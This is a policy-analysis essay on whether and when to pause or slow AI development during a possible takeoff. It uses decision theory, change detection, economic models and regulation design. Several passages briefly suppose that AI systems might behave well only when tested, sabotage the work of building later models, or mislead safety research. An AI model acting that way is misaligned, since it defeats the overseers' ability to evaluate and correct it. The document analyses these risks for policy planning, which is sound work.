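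In a fuller version of Pindyck's model, where the government can act at any time, acting makes sense under his main assumptions only when the benefits are more than twice the costs. But a late policy in his model still stops all the pollution that would have come after it. A late pause might fail to stop an AI takeoff at all, so his case for waiting doesn't carry over directly.

### Waiting three months for the truth

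The figures from the cost–loss rule show how much delay is tolerable. Suppose a pause costs 1, a catastrophe costs 100, and someone's credence in a takeoff is 10%. If the takeoff is real, pausing now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. The average net gain from pausing now is

0.10 × 0.35 × 100 − 1 = 2.5

Now suppose that waiting one quarter would reveal the truth. The government would then pause only if the takeoff was real, and the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by a smaller amount, *e*₂. The average net gain from waiting is

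0.10 × (*e*₂ × 100 − 1) = 10*e*₂ − 0.1

Waiting is better when

10*e*₂ − 0.1 > 2.5, or *e*₂ > 0.26

Nine times out of ten, waiting avoids a needless pause, an average benefit equivalent to 0.9 points of risk. Each point of protection lost by waiting adds 0.1 points of risk on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it gives up fewer than nine of the original 35 points, so that a pause three months later would still cut the risk by more than 26 points.

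In practice, waiting a quarter is unlikely to reveal whether a takeoff is under way, since even METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic left a wide range of possible speedups. Suppose instead that waiting might reveal the strong sign from the earlier example, which appears in 80% of takeoffs and 10% of other cases. At a credence of 10%, a government that waits and pauses only if the sign appears avoids a pause 83% of the time, an expected gain of 0.83. But one takeoff in five produces no sign, so the government also has a 2% chance of missing a real takeoff, an expected loss of 0.02 × 35 = 0.70. The net gain is therefore only 0.13, even if the delay does no harm, and waiting is worthwhile only if the later pause still cuts the risk by more than 33 points.

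This government has no reason to wait for the weak sign from the same example. Even if the sign did not appear, the government's credence would stay above 3%, the level at which a pause is worthwhile, so it would pause either way.

The same calculation gives the credence above which pausing now is better than waiting.

| How much a pause three months later would cut the risk | If waiting reveals the truth | If waiting may bring the strong sign |
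|---|---|---|
| 35 points (nothing lost) | 100% | 12% |
| 30 points | 17% | 8% |
| 26 points | 10% | 6% |
| 20 points | 6% | 5% |
| 0 points | 3% | 3% |

The option to wait can therefore raise the threshold credence well above 3%, but only if the evidence gained by waiting is good and a later pause would work nearly as well as pausing now.

The value of waiting depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts. If the protection from a pause shrank steadily from 35 points at the start of a takeoff to zero at the end, waiting three months to learn the truth would be worthwhile in any takeoff longer than about a year. Waiting for the strong sign would be worthwhile only in a takeoff longer than five years, and few people who expect a takeoff soon expect it to last that long.

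These results depend on the assumption that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a pause. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be only ten times as bad would not pause at a credence of 10%, so they would wait anyway.

### How much evidence should trigger an alarm?

A government that waits will see new measurements every month and has to decide each time whether they are enough to act on. Quickest detection, a branch of statistics, deals with this problem. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes someone watching a stream of noisy measurements whose pattern changes at an unknown moment. The observer wants to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change, without raising too many false alarms beforehand.

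The field began with factory quality control. *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) recounts that Walter Shewhart's early method raised an alarm whenever the latest measurement fell outside set limits. It ignored earlier measurements, so it could be very slow to notice a small change. E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead. Judging each new AI result in isolation has the same weakness as Shewhart's method, because ten mildly surprising results can together be stronger evidence than one shocking result.

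In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev proved that, under certain assumptions, the best rule is to raise the alarm the first time the probability that the change has already happened reaches a fixed threshold. The observer updates this probability after each measurement, and sets the threshold in advance according to how many false alarms they will accept. For AI, this would mean choosing a threshold probability before the evidence arrives and then sticking to it.

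Even the best rule can be slow. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a change so faint that nobody could see it on a graph, a shift in the average of a tenth of a standard deviation. With a threshold of 80%, the alarm comes about 500 measurements after the change. Halme and Koivunen give a formula for the delay when false alarms are rare. If the average shifts by *d* standard deviations and the observer accepts one false alarm every *N* measurements, the delay is roughly

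ln(*N*) ÷ (*d*²/2)

The table applies this to monthly measurements. The formula is only approximate for numbers this small.

| Size of the change | One false alarm a year | One false alarm a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 20 months | 38 months |
| One standard deviation | 5 months | 10 months |
| Two standard deviations | 1 month | 2 months |

If the change is one standard deviation, an observer who accepts only one false alarm a decade would raise the alarm more than halfway through an 18-month takeoff. Accepting one a year would halve the delay. Halving the noise in the measurements would instead cut the original delay to a quarter, so better measurement could save more time than a greater tolerance for false alarms.

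The usual theory assumes every month of delay does equal harm, but in a takeoff the later months could matter much more. Halme and Koivunen describe a version by the engineer Vincent Poor in which the harm from delay compounds. His rule adds a fixed amount to the running total of evidence after every measurement, so the total rises toward an alarm even when the new evidence is neutral.

Applying these methods to AI requires some optimism about the data. The simplest models assume a sudden change, with known patterns before and after it. A takeoff might build up gradually, and nobody knows what the measurements would look like during one. A detector could also correctly identify a change but attribute it to the wrong cause. That might have happened during the 2024 speedup, which probably came from new training methods.

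### Does the evidence arrive during a pause?

Quickest detection usually assumes that measurements continue until the alarm is raised. It is less clear whether they would continue after a government paused development. Two economic models of AI make opposite assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not go back to the old technology. People learn about the danger simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, because if one were coming, it would be more likely to have happened by then. In the paper's example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8%.

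The best policy in this model is to let industries adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower for a more powerful technology because a disaster would do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so the loss from a short delay is relatively smaller.

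Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, so waiting without using it produces no new evidence. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 4. The average result is a loss of 0.2. But widespread use reveals whether the harm is real, and if it isn't, people can gain another 1 in the next period. That adds 0.7 on average, which makes trying the technology worthwhile.

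The gain depends on people being able to withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. If they could not, they would suffer a net loss of 3 in the next period too, which would lower the average result by 0.9 and turn the gain into a loss. In Gans's model, slightly better odds would make it worth trying the technology on a small scale to learn.

The models differ mainly in where they assume knowledge about a new technology comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people might also learn something from early use. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things like drugs and building materials but can miss how people change their behavior around a new product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which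 regulators can require a limited trial before deciding whether to allow an AI system's release. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning in one model, since some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for a while.

Both original models are about adopting AI, and Gans largely leaves aside catastrophes from more general AI. For signs of a takeoff, the relevant activity is developing new AI models. With only time and access, auditors can gather some of the evidence without anyone developing a more capable model. They can go through a company's records, build harder tests for existing models, or compare how quickly researchers work with and without AI.

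The most important question is whether the gains will keep compounding, and answering it probably requires further AI development. If training stops, there is no new progress to measure, so a year without gains during a pause would be almost no evidence of whether a takeoff had been under way.

Gans's argument for adopting AI quickly works best when people can undo what they have done, so it applies less well to a takeoff than it first seems to. The evidence would become clearest as the takeoff progressed, but that same progress would remove the means of responding. In his model, even an optimist should slow down when adoption is irreversible.

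The case for pausing first also depends on how much the government would learn during the pause. Suppose the losses from a year's pause build up evenly, and auditors can establish whether the alarm is real within three months while training is stopped. If the alarm is false, the government can lift the pause after only a quarter of the losses have occurred. This raises the average net gain from pausing now from 2.5 to about 3.2, and waiting is better only if a later pause would still cut the risk by almost 33 points, instead of 26. If the pause itself prevents auditors from finding out, the government has no evidence for lifting it early, and the threshold stays at 26 points.

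## Does a month of delay buy more safety early or late in a takeoff?

A government that decides to slow AI development must also choose when. It can probably delay for only a limited time before rivals catch up or public support runs out. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Suppose the government therefore has 12 months of delay available. It could use them now, save them until AI does nearly all the research, or spread them over the takeoff.

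### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

State risk is danger that builds up the longer the world stays in a risky condition. For example, while a company holds a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the chance that thieves will have stolen it grows each month. Step risk comes with a particular advance, such as deploying a new model before anyone knows whether its goals are sound.

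Going slower increases state risk, because people spend longer in each risky condition. It reduces step risk only if they use the time to make the next advance safer. The net gain from a month of delay is therefore

step risk removed by the month's safety work − state risk during the month

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) uses this trade-off to ask when people should launch superintelligence, which could protect them from other dangers. Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, launching today carries a 10% risk, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining launch risk each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points, and the seventh removes just over half a point. Further waiting adds more risk than it removes, so the best time to launch is after seven years, when the launch risk is about 2%. Binder was surprised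 by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept even more.

State risk can also be a reason to speed up. Bostrom summarizes a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later developed it with Philip Trammell. In the model, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can raise the short-term danger and still improve the odds of long-term survival, because the perilous period ends sooner. Suppose the period lasts until people are twice as rich. At 2% growth, that takes 35 years, and a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 7%. At 4% growth, it takes less than 18 years, so the total is about 5% even if the yearly risk rises to 0.3%.

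This argument is weaker for an AI takeoff because much of the danger comes from the advances themselves. Sudden wealth would also be of little help to a government that had no time to spend it on protection.

Early in a takeoff, a month of delay adds little risk from existing models because they aren't very dangerous. But safety researchers also get less done in that month, since they can't yet study the models that will matter most. Later, both the danger of waiting and the value of the research are greater, so the best time to pause depends on which grows faster.

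### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply after developers build AGI (a term he defines loosely) but before they deploy it widely. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker models and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a restricted setting, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research.

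Bostrom calls these gains a "safety windfall". He expects them to shrink as researchers use up the easiest improvements, so he divides the time after AGI into four phases. The table applies the rates from one of his scenarios to a system that starts with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Phase after AGI exists | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end of the phase | Average points removed per month |
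|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.7 |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 0.29 |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.04 |
| From then on | 2% | Keeps falling slowly | About 0.01 at first |

Before AGI, removing 5% of the same risk per year would lower it by only about 0.08 percentage points a month. A month of delay in the first phase therefore reduces risk by about as much as 20 months of delay before AGI. By these numbers, a government that can delay for 12 months in total should save all of them for the first two phases.

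At the death rate Bostrom uses, a month's delay harms existing people about as much as 0.2 percentage points of added risk. Waiting a month reduces risk by more than that in the second phase and by less in the third, so the best time to launch is after about 1.3 years. His full model, which also gives less weight to distant years of life, gives the same answer for this case. The next table shows the best pause in other cases, where safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives.

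| Years until AGI | 5% risk if launched today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same pause lengths recur because they are the points at which Bostrom assumed progress would slow. Nobody has measured a safety windfall, so the exact lengths mean little. But if there is one, the most valuable time to pause is right after the system is built.

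The best pause is shorter if the world becomes more dangerous while people wait, for example because others use nearly as capable systems to make weapons. When AGI already exists and the launch risk is 20%, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the death rate doubles.

### Launching on evidence instead of on a date

In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how risky the system is. Its chance of causing a catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing each test equals its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten.

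The average risk is 50% at first. By the first test, about two months in, safety work has lowered it to 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate falls to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The planner then compares launching now with continuing safety work until the next test.

The resulting policy is to keep working until the estimated risk is low enough and then launch, so the launch date isn't fixed in advance. In the scenario from the first table, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1% risk, 4.9 years for one that starts at 50%, and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99%.

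Bostrom also compares this policy with launching on the best fixed date. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work in the third phase removes 10% of the risk a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch. These risks are very high for anyone who also cares about future generations.

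Tests this crude can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less reliable if the AI recognized tests and behaved well only during them. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. In 1976, officials went ahead with swine flu vaccinations despite months without a new outbreak.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI, then be ready to slow down before they fully deploy it. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and a planner could make AGI arrive as early as they liked. In his model, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

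Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on counting the people who die while waiting, as when he compares launching now with never launching. His case for pausing late rests on the safety windfall instead. If the total delay is fixed, the launch date and the number of people who die waiting are the same whenever the pause happens. Someone who rejects his focus on existing people can therefore still accept his advice to pause late.

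That advice is harder to follow in a takeoff than in his model, where the pause falls between building a system and launching it. A company might use a new model to help build the next one long before launching it publicly. If the model could sabotage that work, pausing only before the public launch would be too late.

One objection to Bostrom's model is that a planner who counts only the living might never launch. Suppose the best plan today is to wait three years. The people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average, so a planner who repeats the calculation then might decide to wait another three years, and so on every year.

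In the simplest version of the model, the best launch date doesn't change if safety research goes as planned. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. A year later, the risk is 10% and the best wait is 1.6 years, which gives the same launch date.

But if a year later the risk is still 20% and researchers again expect to halve it within a year, the best wait is again 2.6 years. The planner could keep postponing for as long as researchers kept making the same mistaken forecast. A planner who learned from the missed forecast would expect slower progress. If safety work removed only 10% of the risk a year, the best wait would fall to about eight months, because there would be less to gain from waiting. Bostrom also suggests that postponement could become endless if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, since each new group may have its own reasons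 to wait.

### When the AI Futures Project would start

Members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive slowing should be in place from about the Automated Coder milestone, but they disagree about whether to start it today. They all want governments to try moderate pacing now so that officials learn how to do it.

The group cares most about slowing down late in a takeoff, when moving too fast is more dangerous and extra time is more useful because smarter AI can help with safety research and governance. It criticizes one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of computing power that companies can use to improve their models, because most of the delay would come while models were still fairly weak. The rule against using models less than nine months old for AI research would allow faster progress at first and slow it more later.

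Its reasons for starting earlier are mostly about whether a later slowdown would happen at all. A government that planned to wait might change its mind or recognize the milestone too late. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give companies time to improve their security.

On the other hand, slowing down early would use up some of the American lead, and it would delay the Automated Coder milestone more than it would lengthen the takeoff afterward. Delaying the milestone is a poor use of limited time if most of the danger comes during the takeoff, but a good one if much of it comes before.

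### One long pause or several short ones?

*We're not ready* describes a way to spread out the delay. Developers would make a series of small advances and pause after each one until they knew how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. The whole process might take decades.

This example shows when it is better to spread out a much shorter delay than to save it. Suppose three new models arrive during a takeoff, and the government can divide 12 months of delay among them. During each pause, safety work reduces risk at the rates in Bostrom's first two phases. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe, excluding state risk.

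| How the government uses the delay | Each model has a 10% risk | Risks of 1%, 5% and 24% |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27% | 29% |
| 12 months before the first model, helping only that model | 24% | 28% |
| 12 months before the first model, helping all three equally | 16% | 17% |
| Four months before each model | 19% | 20% |
| 12 months before the last model | 24% | 19% |

If safety work helps only with the next model, spreading out the delay is best when the models are equally risky, but saving it all for the last model is slightly better when that model is by far the most dangerous. If the work helps equally with every later model, pausing at the start is best in both cases.

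In the second column, an early pause lowers the first model's risk by 43%. It is better than a late pause only if it also lowers the later models' risks by at least 35%. For that to happen, researchers studying weak models would need to learn almost as much about the far more capable later models as about the weak ones. The example also assumes that research on weak models goes as fast as research on strong ones, which favors an early pause.

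### Will AI be useful before it is dangerous?

The case for saving the delay for later assumes that AI will greatly speed up safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Davidson, the Forethought researcher, thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can significantly help solve the problem. He would rather have an international pause in two years than one now, though he calls his views tentative. He doubts that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved much.

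Some safety researchers think the way models have developed so far supports this view. Models' research skills, such as coding and mathematics, have improved faster than their tendency to misbehave or their ability to sabotage work secretly has grown. If that continues, AI could double the speed of safety research before it became seriously dangerous. These researchers think the evidence mostly rules out the idea that a pause has to come early.

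Others think the safety of today's models is weak evidence about the safety of models that could double the speed of safety research. A model might need the same skills to do that research as to undermine it. Even supporters of a late pause accept that tests of whether models have the right goals are poor. These supporters might change their minds if models stopped getting better at choosing what to research and misbehaved more often or more seriously.

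Safety research is also often harder to check, so people might still have to do much of it after AI has automated the work that makes models more capable. Models could even slow safety research down by producing convincing but mistaken ideas. Davidson is more optimistic about subjects such as philosophy, which need no slow experiments, but he agrees that AI can't speed up work it can't do properly.

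The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether there will be a period when AI is very useful for safety research and people can still control it. If there is, it makes sense to save most of the delay for that period. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes that useful, a month of delay late in the takeoff could be worth less than an early one.

Saving a month of delay for late in a takeoff does no good if the late pause never happens. If a late month is worth ten early ones, saving the delay is better as long as the late pause has more than a 10% chance of happening. If a late month is worth only two early ones, that chance has to be above 50%, and Dickens's argument that pausing gets harder as AI approaches human level would be a strong reason to start early.

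A short early pause could change the odds of a late one. Suppose a late month is worth ten early ones, and the late pause has a 40% chance of happening. Using one of the 12 months now would be worthwhile if the practice and precedent raised that chance to at least 43%. But if people thought the first pause had been pointless and the chance fell to 30%, the government would lose more than a quarter of the expected benefit.

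## How can one choose when nobody can state the odds?

The calculations about whether and when to pause all need probabilities, but some decision rules don't. Under a robust rule, people look for an action that would turn out acceptably in every case they can't rule out, regardless of how likely each case is.

### The worst outcome and the worst regret

A government using maximin, or worst-case choice, picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, instead selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result of an action and the best result available in the same circumstances. If a government pauses on a false alarm, its regret is whatever it lost by pausing, because it would have lost nothing by doing nothing.

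The table uses figures from the cost–loss rule. A pause counts as a loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 10. A takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which a pause lowers to 40%. The average loss in a takeoff is therefore 7.5 without a pause and 5 with one, including the loss from the pause itself.

| | Loss in a takeoff | Loss without a takeoff | Regret in a takeoff | Regret without a takeoff | Largest regret |
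|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **No pause** | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Maximin and minimax regret both favor a pause here, but they disagree if the loss from a catastrophe is only 3. The worst loss is then 2.2 with a pause and 2.25 without one, so maximin still favors pausing. But the largest regret is 1 with a pause and 0.05 without one, so minimax regret favors not pausing.

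In general, the largest regret from pausing is *C*, the cost of the pause. The largest regret from not pausing is *eL* − *C*, the loss a pause would have prevented minus its cost. Minimax regret therefore favors a pause when

*C* < *eL* − *C*, or *C*/(*eL*) < 1/2

The fraction *C*/(*eL*) is the threshold credence. So with two actions and two states of the world, a government that follows minimax regret pauses exactly when the threshold is below 50%. It acts as if it thought a takeoff was 50% likely, although nobody has given that estimate. A government that follows maximin pauses whenever the threshold is below 100%, as if it thought a takeoff was certain.

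That is a large hidden assumption for a rule that is supposed to need no probabilities. In the table, the threshold is 29%. Someone with a credence of 23% would not pause, but would if they followed minimax regret.

### Can evidence change the answer?

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could leave people acting as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they had. The economist Charles Manski takes up this complaint in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He applies both rules to whole plans for responding to evidence, as the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed, and not just to single actions.

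Suppose auditors look for the strong sign from the earlier example, which appears in 80% of takeoffs and 10% of other cases, and that looking causes no delay. If the government pauses only when the sign appears, its average regret is 0.5 in a takeoff, because it misses one takeoff in five, and 0.1 without one. Its largest regret is half what it would be if it always paused, so minimax regret favors using the evidence. But its average loss in a takeoff is 5.5, compared with 5 if it always paused, so maximin favors pausing whatever the auditors find. Manski finds the same difference in medical trials. Doctors who use minimax regret usually choose roughly as they would if they simply picked the treatment that did best in the trial, while under maximin the trial results don't affect the choice.

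Maximin can also base a decision on a scenario in which the choice hardly matters. Suppose officials add a scenario in which a secret project abroad causes a catastrophe whatever they do. Pausing then loses 11 and not pausing loses 10, so maximin now favors not pausing. The largest regrets stay at 1 for pausing and 2.5 for not pausing, so minimax regret still favors a pause. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason to prefer minimax regret.

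### Adding a moderate slowdown

Suppose the government could also slow development moderately. This costs 0.4 and lowers the risk of catastrophe in a takeoff by 20 percentage points instead of 35. The next table also includes a much more drastic option, destroying the chips in the largest AI data centers, which costs 3 and lowers the risk by 60 points, from 75% to 15%.

| Response | Loss in a takeoff | Loss without a takeoff | Largest regret, without the drastic option | Largest regret, with it |
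|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Moderate slowdown | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Pause | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Destroy the chips | 4.5 | 3 | | 3 |

Without the drastic option, minimax regret favors the slowdown because it limits the regret from both mistakes. Someone with a credence of 50% would still pause, since their average loss would be 3 with a pause and 3.15 with a slowdown. So once there is a third action, the rule no longer matches a 50% credence. Its choice also depends on the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is 100, the rule favors a pause, and if it is 3, the rule favors doing nothing.

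A government might also pause only part of the industry. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that when a planner can give different treatments to different people, the minimax-regret choice is to use some of each. By his formula, the government in the first table should pause about 71% of frontier development, which would lower the largest regret to 0.71. This assumes that pausing 71% of development gives 71% of the protection, as treating 71% of patients might. That probably would not hold for AI, because one company left out of the pause could start a takeoff.

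### An option that nobody chooses

The last column of the table shows that adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can still change the answer. Here that option is destroying the chips, which the rule excludes because its largest regret is 3. But adding it raises the regret of every other response in a takeoff, and the answer changes from a slowdown to a pause. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954, because he thought a bad option should not affect the choice among the others.

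It also lets people manipulate the decision. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any response win if it is the single best one in some scenario. Campaigners for a pause could propose destroying chips. Companies could instead add a subsidized race to the original three options. The race would gain 3 without a takeoff and lose 9 with one, and including it would tip the answer to doing nothing. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help decide each year which network projects to start.

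Manski replies that this kind of consistency matters only if breaking it leads to worse results. An option is clearly bad if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. When minimax regret yields a single winner, that winner is never such an option. In the example, both the slowdown and the pause are defensible, since each does better in one of the two states.

This is a good defense if one planner draws up the options honestly, but a weaker one if companies and campaigners can add their own. But a decoy must be the best response in at least one scenario, so officials can demand evidence that the scenario is credible before they add it. Anderson and Zachary also suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes it harder for one extreme proposal to change the answer.

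### Who decides which disasters count?

The choice of scenarios matters even more than the choice of options, and an extreme scenario can change the decision however unlikely it is. Suppose officials accept that a pause might become permanent, with a loss of 10. The largest regret from pausing rises from 1 to 10, so in a choice between pausing and doing nothing, they should do nothing. If they then accept that a catastrophe might bring a loss of 100, the largest regret from doing nothing rises to 34, and they should pause.

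A long list of scenarios doesn't solve this. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner is setting a single quantity, such as a speed limit, at most two scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions. People who refuse to make up probabilities may therefore end up arguing over which two scenarios to include. Manski says the list should come from credible theory and data, but people disagree about what is credible for AI takeoffs.

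One compromise is to use a range of probabilities. If officials agree that the chance of a takeoff is between 5% and 30%, they can compare each option's largest average regret within that range. With the figures from the first table, that regret is 0.95 for pausing and 0.75 for doing nothing, so the rule now favors doing nothing. Even a rough range can reverse the answer, which is a good reason to use what forecasters know.

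Climate researchers have found another compromise. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 versions of models linking climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but applies minimax regret across the models, because nobody knows which is right. This approach favors cutting emissions faster. For AI, analysts could similarly average over the cost of a pause but apply minimax regret to the question of whether better software alone can sustain a takeoff.

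### Looking for the places where a plan fails

Lempert and Popper, at the research organization RAND, started work in the early 1990s on what became robust decision making. Analysts who use it look for actions that work reasonably well whatever happens, instead of the best action for the most likely future. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes how they test a plan by running a model thousands or even millions of times across plausible futures. They then search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail, and use what they find to compare or improve plans. Lempert gives the example of Sacramento's regional transportation plan, which had to improve mobility and meet strict greenhouse gas targets.

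A small version for AI might use 12 futures. A takeoff either happens or doesn't, the loss from a catastrophe is 3, 10 or 100, and restrictions work either as well as in the earlier example or half as well. The table counts the futures in which each response does much worse than the best of the three.

| Response | Worse by more than 0.5 | Worse by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
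| Moderate slowdown | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Pause | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The slowdown fails in the fewest futures under the stricter standard and the pause under the looser one, so someone still has to decide how bad a result must be to count as a failure. Counting futures also gives each the same weight, which is much like giving them equal probabilities.

Knowing which conditions make a plan fail is more useful than counting its failures. The slowdown fails only in takeoffs where a catastrophe would do at least ten times as much harm as a pause. Analysts could then try to fix the plan, for example by turning the slowdown into a pause if auditors found strong signs of a takeoff. They would test the new plan too, since the signs might come late or the government might not act on them.

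*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI. It argues that companies' safety policies are good at controlling what one company releases but help little when the policies' assumptions are wrong. Requiring everyone to agree on assumptions first can cause gridlock, and planning for a single future can make people overconfident. Robust decision making can't show that a plan will work in a future nobody thought to include.

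### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning to what a company might learn and want. In their model, a company scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't reverse the scaling. The company is more eager to scale than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the company might discover.

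Of the many rules the regulator could use, including taxes and a fixed cap, an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator sets a hard cap on how far the company can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns. The cap is as far as the regulator would scale the technology itself, given what it knows. If the regulator would double the size of the largest training runs this year, a company that wants to quadruple them must stop at double, but one whose own tests go badly can stop sooner without a penalty.

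No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by controlling the technology directly, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit does at least as well as direct control on average. If the company scales up to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If it holds back, it has had bad news or wants to be able to stop later. Since the company is keener to scale than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is good enough for society too.

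In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a long run without a disaster can leave a company just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A simple tax on research puts no limit on how bad the worst case can be for society, but a hard cap protects against this weak optimism. Such optimism seems quite likely in AI, where a catastrophe might come with few smaller disasters beforehand.

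A guarantee is of little use if the regulator will later want to abandon the rule, as it might after learning that some of the cases it guarded against can't happen. A company that expected this might speed up or slow down to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that among rules with the best guarantee whatever the company learns or wants, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem. The other rules have the same cap but in effect reward the company for scaling up to it. The regulator would later gain by removing that reward, because the company would then be more willing to stop when it got bad news.

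These results still depend partly on probabilities. The regulator and the company start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be beneficial, and the cap depends on that estimate. If it is badly wrong, the cap could be far too loose or too strict. The model also leaves out foreign rivals that might ignore the limit. It is a good argument for this form of regulation, but it can't be used to determine how fast AI development should go.

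### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A government might want to promise that AI development will stay below a certain level of danger and that any resulting delay won't let a rival take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The first promise is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month, and the second is a deadline that lets no milestone in AI capabilities arrive more than 12 months late.

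In Gan's example, a takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The ceiling on risk is just under 5% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's central estimate of their productivity, each halving takes nearly three months even if all computing power goes to safety, which adds up to at least 17.2 months.

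The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, 30 months isn't enough, and the government can't keep both promises under any rule. It then has to accept more danger or more delay.

Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. For the first year, companies use all their computing power for safety research. They then develop AI at the original pace, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping up that pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Gan can't say whether some other plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the central estimate.

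At 69%, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but the loss comes early, because they get no service for the first 30 months. If the government could rule out any productivity below the central estimate, another version of the plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%, though customers would still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

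The 8% and 13% depend on inputs that are judgments rather than measurements, though the formulas also work with other inputs. The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the year of delay come from the AI Futures Project's examples. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that strict rules could lower the risk to 40%, treating those rules as a one-year pause at the start. The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than the central estimate.

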